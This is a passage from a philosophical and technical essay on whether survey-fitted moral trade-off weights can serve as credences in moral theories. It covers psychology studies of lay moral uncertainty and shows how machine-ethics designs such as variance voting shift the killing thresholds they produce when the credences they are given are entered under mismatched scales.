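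Aboodi is replying to Jennifer Carr, who argued in 2020 that people can maximise expected value without comparing theories. On her account, a person divides her credence among hypotheses about how valuable the options are, and never needs to ask which theory each hypothesis belongs to. Aboodi answers that leaving out theories doesn't help unless the person built her hypotheses on one unit. The man with the blog and the manuscript is already thinking about functions, and he still lacks an exchange rate.

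Carr's account suggests another way to read the running example. Suppose a person has no theories in mind and is unsure how bad a killing is, measured in lives. If m is the number of lives whose loss would be equally bad, the expected lead for killing is n minus the average of m, weighted by her credences. Here are three people who all have a temperature of 2.5 lives:

| Credences about how bad one killing is | Average | Coefficients |
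|---|---|---|
| Certain that it equals 5 lives (Petra) | 5 | 0.4 and 2.0 |
| 50% that it equals 2 lives, 50% that it equals 8 | 5 | 0.4 and 2.0 |
| 90% that it equals 1 life, 10% that it equals 41 | 5 | 0.4 and 2.0 |

The exchange rate of five lives is the average value of m, weighted by her credences. The coefficients don't show how widely those credences are spread, which is what would make her uncertain. On this reading, a fit describes her best estimate of how bad killing is and leaves out her uncertainty.

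### A rate of trade

If Petra is typical, the simplest interpretation of the coefficients is correct. Their ratio is the number of lives she thinks offsets a killing, and it does not reflect her credences.

Some evidence suggests that many people trade moral considerations off against each other. Theisen's psychology dissertation, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), discusses experiments in which Guzmán and colleagues (2022) added intermediate options to sacrificial dilemmas and varied how many people would die or survive. Participants often chose a compromise over either extreme, and they adjusted their choices to the numbers. This is evidence against the idea that most people are like Fay, whose answers ignore the numbers.

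As Theisen points out, however, people may prefer a compromise because they are convinced it is the best option or because they don't know which extreme is right. The first motive resembles Petra's and the second Eve's. The experiments did not measure uncertainty separately, so we can't tell from them which motive people had.

Theisen makes the same criticism of process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski brought to sacrificial dilemmas in 2013. It compares dilemmas where the two theories agree that harming someone is wrong with dilemmas where they conflict. A person's sensitivity to consequences, U, is how much less often she refuses when the theories conflict:

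U = (share of refusals when the theories agree) − (share of refusals when they conflict)

A second formula measures how sensitive she is to rules. The method assumes that each answer comes from one consideration or the other, which is close to how Maya decides. To apply it to the four people, we can use killing one person to save nobody as the case where the theories agree.

| Sensitivity to consequences, U | 2 net lives | 5 net lives | 50 net lives |
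|---|---|---|---|
| Eve and Petra | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Fay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maya | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Eve and Petra seem to care little about consequences in one survey and a lot in another, although their values never change. For Maya, dividing U by 0.9 to correct for slips gives her credence, 0.6. Theisen objects that a sensitivity may already combine how important a person thinks a consideration is with how certain she is about it, and the method can't separate the two. The table also shows that, for people who weigh considerations, a sensitivity depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose.

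### Strength of motivation

A fitted weight may measure how strongly a consideration moves someone, with belief only one source of that strength. A proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Makins gives this reading some support. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, he argues that people should ask how much they would desire an option, supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it.

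On this proposal, each theory's numbers are the strengths of one person's desires, which are easier to compare than the verdicts of rival theories. The conversion rate becomes a fact about her psychology. For Eve, it would mean that her aversion to killing, supposing deontology is true, is as strong as her aversion to the loss of 7.5 lives, supposing utilitarianism is true. Her coefficients would measure how strongly each theory motivates her, discounted by her doubts about it. Her credence would still be a separate quantity that the fit does not estimate.

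Some philosophers, called non-cognitivists, go further and deny that moral judgments are beliefs. They hold that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing an attitude such as a desire. In *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of their book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain why this view has trouble with uncertainty. A moral judgment has a degree of certainty, which they call certitude, and assigns a degree of importance. A person can be nearly sure that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, or half sure that eating meat is very wrong. Desires don't seem to have enough structure to represent both certitude and importance.

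The fitted coefficient has this problem too, since it is one number where there ought to be two. A non-cognitivist who thinks that only the strength of the desire is real could accept the coefficient, apart from noise, as a full description of a person's moral outlook. But she could then no longer distinguish a person who doubts that killing is wrong from one who is sure it is wrong but only slightly. MacAskill and colleagues say that even non-cognitivists generally agree that their theory has to explain moral uncertainty, and Theisen describes recent attempts to explain it as a conflict between attitudes, similar to ambivalence.

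A fitted weight may also reflect motives that have nothing to do with morality. Someone may refuse to push a man off a bridge because the thought makes her feel sick, while believing that she ought to push him. Her coefficient for violations would be large, but it would be a poor guide to what she thinks is right.

### If theories cannot be compared

Gracely, a sceptic about comparing theories, concluded in 1996 that a person should act on the theory she finds most credible. Gustafsson and Torpman defended a similar view in 2014 under the name "My Favourite Theory". *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) offers a counterexample to expected choiceworthiness and a larger family of rules, and argues that they fail because they rest on the false assumption that comparisons of value between theories are meaningful.

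If these sceptics are right, the sum that Eve calculates is not the expected value of anything. She would still have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but the rate of 7.5 lives would correspond to nothing in morality, and no normalisation could correctly turn her coefficients into credences. She might still do the sum, but the rate she used would be a fact about her alone. Respondents who share the sceptics' doubts would probably behave like Fay, and a weighted-sum model fitted to their answers could not recover a credence.

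Most philosophers in this debate now reject the rule that Fay follows. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against it in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, and Theisen notes that some of its former defenders, including Gustafsson, have given it up. Theisen gives the example of a gynaecologist who is 70% sure that a fetus at 12 weeks has no moral status. Someone following Fay's rule would perform the abortion. With Theisen's values for the outcomes, performing it has an expected value of −30 and refusing has −28, so Eve's rule narrowly favours refusing. Theisen chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that the moral theories share a common scale, which a sceptic would dispute.

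Riedener, whose theorem derives credences from judgments about stated probabilities, takes a position between the sceptics and their opponents. He defends constructivism, the view that comparisons between theories result from reasonable deliberation about what to do given uncertainty about the theories, and do not hold independently of the people who are uncertain. For a constructivist, the judgments about hedging come first, and the conversion rate summarises them.

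On Riedener's account, a quantity that the data leave undetermined may have no definite value. An earlier table listed three respondents with the same coefficients and credences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 in utilitarianism, as though each had a definite credence that the researcher couldn't see. On this account, they differ only if they would judge cases with stated probabilities differently. If a real respondent has never thought about such cases and has no dispositions to judge them, there may be no fact about which of the three credences she has. And since constructivism appeals to reasonable deliberation, a researcher would learn rather little about how theories compare from quick answers in an online survey, even if he could separate the quantities.

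### What sets a credence apart

Beliefs respond to arguments in a way that tastes and habits usually don't. Suppose a good argument for utilitarianism raises Eve, Fay and Maya's credence in the theory from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else about them. Petra is certain of her own theory, so the argument does not change her mind.

| Probability of choosing to kill, after the argument | 2 net lives | 5 net lives | 50 net lives |
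|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 52% | 84% | 100% |
| Petra | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Fay | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Maya | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Eve and Petra used to give identical answers and now give different ones. Fay became more confident without changing any answers, but she would change all of them at once if her credence fell below a half.

In a real study, such a result would have another explanation. An argument for utilitarianism is likely to rest on the claim that saving lives matters a great deal or that killing is not so special. A pluralist with no credence in utilitarianism could accept either claim and change her exchange rate, because what she values has changed. The researcher could avoid this problem by using an argument that has nothing to do with killing. For example, many people object to utilitarianism because it seems to require them to give away most of their income. If Eve accepts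 this as evidence against the theory, her credence might fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and she would then require 11.25 net lives, instead of five, before killing someone. Petra never believed utilitarianism, so this objection gives her no reason to change her mind about trolleys.

An effect of that kind would be good but not conclusive evidence of a credence, because reading about how much utilitarianism demands might simply make people less inclined to help strangers. The researcher could check for this by looking at several rules. Suppose the deontological theory forbids both killing and lying, and Eve's odds on utilitarianism fall by half. The number of lives she requires before killing should double, and so should the number she requires before lying, since both depend on the same credence. A weaker motive to help strangers need not change both numbers by the same factor.

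Reported belief also helps here, because Eve should report some confidence in both theories and Petra in neither. A researcher can check these reports against judgments about stated probabilities. If a mixing proportion is a credence, it should also stay the same when the stakes change, because whether utilitarianism is true does not depend on how many people are on the track.

### How lay people handle moral uncertainty

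Theisen argues that psychologists still lack a theory of how people choose when they are morally uncertain. In his dissertation, he tests whether philosophers' concepts fit lay people, starting with whether people experience uncertainty about values as distinct from uncertainty about facts.

To find out, he and Markus Germar developed a questionnaire called the Moral Uncertainty Scale. Nine philosophers who had published on the subject rated the draft questions, and ten lay people thought aloud as they answered them. Then 265 participants each described a moral issue they were unsure about and answered the questions about it. Their answers fell into three groups, concerning missing information, unclear consequences and values. In a second study, 402 participants each judged eight scenarios in which the researchers varied how certain the facts were and how strongly values conflicted.

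The three groups appeared again. Making the facts uncertain raised scores for factual uncertainty, and adding conflicts of value raised scores for uncertainty about values, but each change also had a smaller effect on the scores it was not meant to affect. The scale partly measures how unsure people are overall, and Theisen recommends controlling for this.

A researcher could use the scale to look for differences between people like Eve, who doubts which values are correct, and people like Petra, who doesn't. But the scale measures doubt about a particular case, and Petra might also feel unsure when exactly five lives are at stake. According to Theisen, lay people's uncertainty seems to be mostly about how to weigh conflicting requirements, and less about which of several separate claims is true. That is a better match for someone with a spread of credences about how bad killing is than for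 Eve, who divides her credence between two theories.

Two further studies examined what people mean when they say they are morally unsure. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty tend to describe it as uncertainty about an objective fact. In the first study, most participants described it as ambivalence. The second study distinguished ambivalence more sharply from uncertainty about facts, and more than two thirds of the answers then described moral uncertainty as uncertainty about the norms of one's culture or about one's own values. Most people said they would try to resolve it by introspection or by asking an expert. Theisen concludes that researchers should avoid talking about moral facts or percentages when asking the public about moral uncertainty. These findings make it harder to check a fitted weight against a reported credence, because a person who thinks she is uncertain about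 herself may not have a probability to report.

In a separate experiment, Theisen and James Andow tested whether people think someone's moral beliefs affect what she ought to do. The 251 participants each picked five actions they morally rejected from a list of 39. They read about someone doing each one, said how much that person was to blame, and then learned more and could revise their answer. In four of the five trials, they learned that the person had sincerely believed the action was right. The descriptions varied in whether she had examined her view enough and whether the evidence available to her was misleading.

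Even when she had examined her view properly and had been misled, participants reduced their blame only slightly more than in a control trial, and the difference could easily be chance (d = −0.15, p = 0.28). In two of the other three conditions, they blamed her more than in the control trial. If people think that moral convictions make so little difference to blame, they may not approve of acting on one's credences as Eve does. But a person can do what is reasonable given her own beliefs and still be blameworthy, and Theisen warns that people may see being certain of something false quite differently from being unsure. People may also act on their credences without any view on whether they should.

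More direct evidence would come from relating people's beliefs about theories to their judgments of dilemmas. Theisen, Germar and Funke (2021), in *Taking moral uncertainty into account*, mention a first study in which people gave a probability to consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism). The effect of that probability on their own evaluation of an action depended on how uncertain they were. This would be hard to explain if everyone were like Fay, who consults only the theory she thinks most likely.

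A single interaction from one study is weak evidence, and Theisen and colleagues planned a replication. Participants would complete a questionnaire on their sympathy for utilitarianism, judge four sacrificial dilemmas, and answer 11 questions about how uncertain they were in each. The dilemmas differed in whether the agent kills with direct physical contact and whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect.

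Jabarian (2023), in *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale*, surveyed a large, representative sample of people in the United States about values such as freedom and equality, trade-offs between values, and moral dilemmas. Respondents reported uncertainty, and how much they reported depended on what they were judging. Two of his four kinds of scale measure ambivalence and difficulty, which people can report without assuming that there is a moral fact to be uncertain about. This is roughly the neutral wording that Theisen asks for.

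An experiment could also change people's moral views and observe what they do. Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger (2023), in *Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty*, studied how experts' advice on normative questions affects donations. A change in donations, whatever its size, would not by itself distinguish Eve, who has raised her credence in a theory that favours giving, from Petra, who has decided that strangers matter more than she thought. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look at a choice that the advice did not mention but the same theory covers, such as whether to kill one person to save five.

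## What happens when fitted weights are used as credences

Some designs for automated decision systems need a credence in each moral theory as an input. Weight shares from a published fit would be convenient to use, but they depend on the conversion rate the researcher assumed, and the designer's system may use a different one.

### A learning system that takes credences

An early design of this kind appeared in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, in which Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained artificial agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Here each theory has its own reward, which is its choiceworthiness, and the agent has a fixed credence in each theory. The simplest way to combine them is

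reward = C₁ × CW₁ + C₂ × CW₂ + …

This is expected choiceworthiness with every conversion rate set to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman warn that if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second will get too much weight. In their example, an agent can divert a trolley so that it hits a bystander. Deontology assigns hitting the bystander a value of −1 on one coding and −10 on another, and both codings represent the same theory. With equal credences, the agent should divert the trolley to save more than one net life on the first coding and more than ten on the second. Since the trolley threatens at most ten people, the agent would never divert it on the second coding.

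The number assigned to a violation is especially arbitrary because many philosophers hold that right and wrong, unlike good and bad, do not come in degrees (Knoks and Slavkovik 2026, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*). A theory that only sorts actions into right and wrong doesn't determine whether a wrong action should score −1 or −10, so the designer has to decide.

Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem with equal-variance scaling. The system, which they call variance voting, gives each action the score

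score(A) = C₁ × (Q₁(A) − μ₁) / σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(A) − μ₂) / σ₂ + …

and takes the action with the highest score. Q₁(A) is the total choiceworthiness that theory 1 expects from action A and everything that follows it, and μ₁ is the average of Q₁ over the available actions. To get σ₁, the system calculates the variance of Q₁ across the available actions, averages it over the situations the agent meets, and takes the square root. Subtracting μ₁ does not affect which action scores highest, so the effective weight of a theory is its credence divided by its standard deviation:

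w₁ = C₁ / σ₁

As long as the standard deviations stay constant, the system learns the same behaviour as an ordinary agent with the single reward w₁ × CW₁ + w₂ × CW₂. Recoding a violation from −1 to −10 also multiplies σ by ten, so the decision stays the same.

### How the threshold moves from 5 lives to 30

Suppose that a designer takes credences from a survey, as Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, and uses the respondent whose coefficients are 0.4 per net life and 2.0 per violation. The researcher measured lives in units of one and reported the coefficients as shares of 17% and 83%. The designer enters these shares as credences and scales the theories by the survey's standard deviations, which are 3 for net lives and 0.5 for violations. The effective weights are then 0.167 / 3 = 0.056 per life and 0.833 / 0.5 = 1.67 per violation. Their ratio is 30, so the system refuses to kill one person until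 30 net lives are at stake. The respondent's own threshold was 5, and at nine net lives she chose to kill 83% of the time.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the researcher divides both variables by their ranges, the shares are 67% for lives and 33% for violations. A designer who enters these shares into the simple reward, with lives and violations in their raw units, gets a system that is indifferent to committing one violation to save 0.333 / 0.667 = 0.5 net lives. It would kill one person to save two, which the respondent refused to do 83% of the time.

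Both errors follow from one formula. If the researcher's scaling equates a violation with k₁ lives, the ratio of the deontological share to the utilitarian share is 5 / k₁. If the designer's system equates a violation with k₂ lives, it is indifferent at

n = 5 × k₂ / k₁

net lives. The table gives this threshold for three ways of calculating the shares and three ways of scaling the system.

| Shares calculated with | Utilitarian share | System uses raw units | System uses equal variance | System uses equal range |
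|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives counted singly | 17% | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| Equal variance | 55% | 0.8 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Equal range | 67% | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |

The system reproduces the respondent's threshold only if the designer keeps the units of the fit. If the system also counts lives singly, using the shares of 17% and 83% as credences does no harm. The credences then act as rescaled coefficients, and the decisions are the same whether or not they are anyone's degrees of belief.

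Using the same method of scaling on both sides is not quite enough, because Ecoffet and Lehman's rule measures the spread between the options within each decision, whereas the researcher measured the spread of net lives across dilemmas. Applied to the same twenty dilemmas, their rule equates a violation with 8.2 lives instead of 6, so the shares of 17% and 83% would put the threshold at 41 net lives.

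The standard deviations also depend on the environment the system works in. Ecoffet and Lehman show this by adding a "doomsday" option that harms a great many people. Both theories reject it and the agent never chooses it, but the agent stops diverting the trolley in many cases where it used to. The new option increases the spread of the utilitarian values much more than the spread of the deontological ones, so each ordinary life counts for less. In a simplified version with one decision per episode, equal credences and the values they list, the threshold for diverting rises from about 5 net lives to about 31. A designer could therefore enter the correct equal-variance shares for the survey and still get a different threshold after deployment.

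### Voting budgets and random choice

Variance voting is one of two systems that Ecoffet and Lehman train. In the other, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes to spend on actions. The system multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the winning action. In a single trolley problem each program spends its whole budget on its preferred action, however little is at stake, so the theory with the higher credence always wins. Shares of 17% and 83% would make such a system refuse to kill for any number of lives, and shares of 67% and 33% would make it kill for any net gain at all. The same answers would thus produce two systems that disagree in every dilemma where the theories conflict. (When agents faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the programs saved some votes for it, and the number of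 lives began to matter.)

Using mixing proportions as credences can also produce choices that differ from the person's. In the previous section, Maya followed utilitarianism in 60% of her answers and deontology in 40%, regardless of the stakes. If a designer enters these proportions into the equal-variance system with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the system always refuses to kill below four net lives and always kills above four. Maya chose to kill 59% of the time at both two and fifty net lives.

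A system could reproduce her rates, apart from her slips, by drawing one theory at random for each decision, with probabilities equal to the proportions. This would require no conversion rate. Ecoffet and Lehman reject this method, known as random dictator, because it can never choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, even if every theory ranks it a close second. It can also draw any theory with a nonzero credence, so a theory with a credence of 0.1% that favoured shutting down the internet forever would have a 63% chance of being drawn at least once in 1,000 decisions.

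### Where later systems get their credences

Martinho and colleagues take credences from a fitted choice model. They treat each latent class's coefficients as a moral theory and redefine the credence in that theory as the class's share of the population. They fitted the model to 1,584 choices by 99 Dutch car commuters about road schemes that changed vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. This produced three classes, with shares of 0.14, 0.65 and 0.22. People in the smallest class care only about lower vehicle tax, so the system has a credence of 0.14 in a view that few people would call a moral theory.

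To score a policy, the system multiplies each class's fitted utility by the class's share and sums the results. It does not rescale the classes first, so each class's temperature affects how much it counts. If the largest class had the same values but answered twice as noisily, its coefficients would halve, which would affect the scores as much as cutting its share from 0.65 to 0.32. In these data the distortion is small. Multiplying each share by the total size of the class's four coefficients gives the classes about 11%, 70% and 19% of the influence. The classes also made little difference to decisions, since the system and a one-class model differed on only 85 of 5,000 simulated pairs of policies.

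Credences could also come from philosophers instead of the public. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned three copies of a language model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combined their scores. They cite Kyle Bogosian's proposal to use the share of philosophers who endorse each theory as the credence in it. In the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, the shares were 32% for consequentialism, 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics, so Takeshita and colleagues gave the three theories equal weight. A philosopher who is 51% confident in her favourite theory adds as much to its endorsement rate as one who is certain of it.

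The exact rates would have made no difference when the system compares two actions. It divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the actions being compared. With two actions, this makes the gap between their scores the same size for every theory, so the system takes a majority vote among the three theories. Entering 32%, 31% and 37% would give the same result, because any two of these figures add up to more than the third. In one test, the combined system's output matched the moral judgments of three doctoral students in philosophy on 14 of 16 pairs of actions. A model trained on common-sense morality matched them on 13. The test provides little evidence about credences or scales, since neither the credences nor the strength of any theory's preference could affect the vote.

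Szabo and Modgil also use population shares as credences, but adjust them to the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to save only one of two hospital rooms in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the insulin, and 0.4 in deontology, which favours the patient. Its utilitarian calculation depends on a hasty forecast of how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for the insulin room. Rescaling the credences to sum to 1 leaves utilitarianism with 0.13, or 0.2 with a more cautious adjustment.

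They assume that saving the insulin is worth 1 on utilitarianism and saving the patient is worth 3 on deontology, with each alternative worth 0. With the cautious adjustment, the insulin room scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the patient's room scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would also save the patient without the adjustment, because the insulin room would then score 0.6, which is still less than 1.2. The adjustment changes the decision only if the deontological value lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A designer would need to know the scale precisely enough to place the value in that range before the adjusted credences could matter.

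Using different credences for different actions also makes the choice depend on each theory's arbitrary zero point. In another example, the robot saves the patient even though both theories prefer the insulin room.

| | Insulin room | Patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | 1 | 0 |
| Value on a second theory, which also has rules | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
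| Adjusted credence in the second theory | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Score | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a flaw. But subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's values gives the scores 1 and 0, and the robot now saves the insulin. If a theory's zero point is arbitrary, the same theories and credences support both decisions. A fitted choice model cannot supply this zero point, because it estimates only differences between options.

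Other designs do without credences. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the usual approach in reinforcement learning as letting people train the agent or give feedback on its behaviour, without asking whether the feedback is suitable. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) ask stakeholders to rank the theories, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome, their system checks whether another action would have made violating a theory less likely, so the theories do not need a common unit.

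The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving, so the expected number of deaths is 0.84. If he steals the insulin, it is 0.5, counting the risk to the neighbour, so stealing prevents 0.34 expected deaths. A designer who uses a ranking cannot make the mistakes in the table of thresholds, because a ranking contains no numbers to rescale. But a ranking cannot represent someone who would steal to prevent 0.34 expected deaths but not to prevent 0.01, because her choices depend on an exchange rate between theft and expected deaths, which is what a fit measures best.

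### What to report from a fit

A researcher can safely give a designer the exchange rate as long as the units are included. For the example respondent, the rate is five net lives per killing. A system that scores options as net lives minus five times the number of killings will reproduce her point of indifference without a credence. It does not need her temperature either, because it always takes the option with the higher score.

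The designer also needs to know the range of stakes in the survey, which here was 0 to 10 net lives and at most one killing. Outside that range, the prediction depends on the form of the model. At 50 net lives, the weighted sum predicts that nearly every answer will favour killing, but in one of the earlier mixtures only 55% of answers did, up from 42% at 5 net lives.

If the designer needs credences, the researcher can list the credences that the answers imply under several conversion rates. Each row of the following table describes the same answers, and the designer has to take the credence and the conversion rate from the same row.

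| Lives per violation | Implied credence in utilitarianism | Threshold | Threshold if the odds on utilitarianism double | Threshold if the credence is reset to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The last two columns matter to designers who expect to revise the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman train their agents on many credences so that a designer can change them later without retraining. If new evidence doubles the odds on utilitarianism, the threshold falls to 2.5 net lives in every row, so the designer can make this change without knowing which row is correct. Resetting the credence to, say, 0.8 from a later survey gives thresholds from 0.25 to 12.5 net lives, depending on the row. In the last row, the reset makes the system more reluctant to kill than the respondent was, because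 0.8 is lower than the credence of 0.91 that her answers imply at 50 lives per violation.
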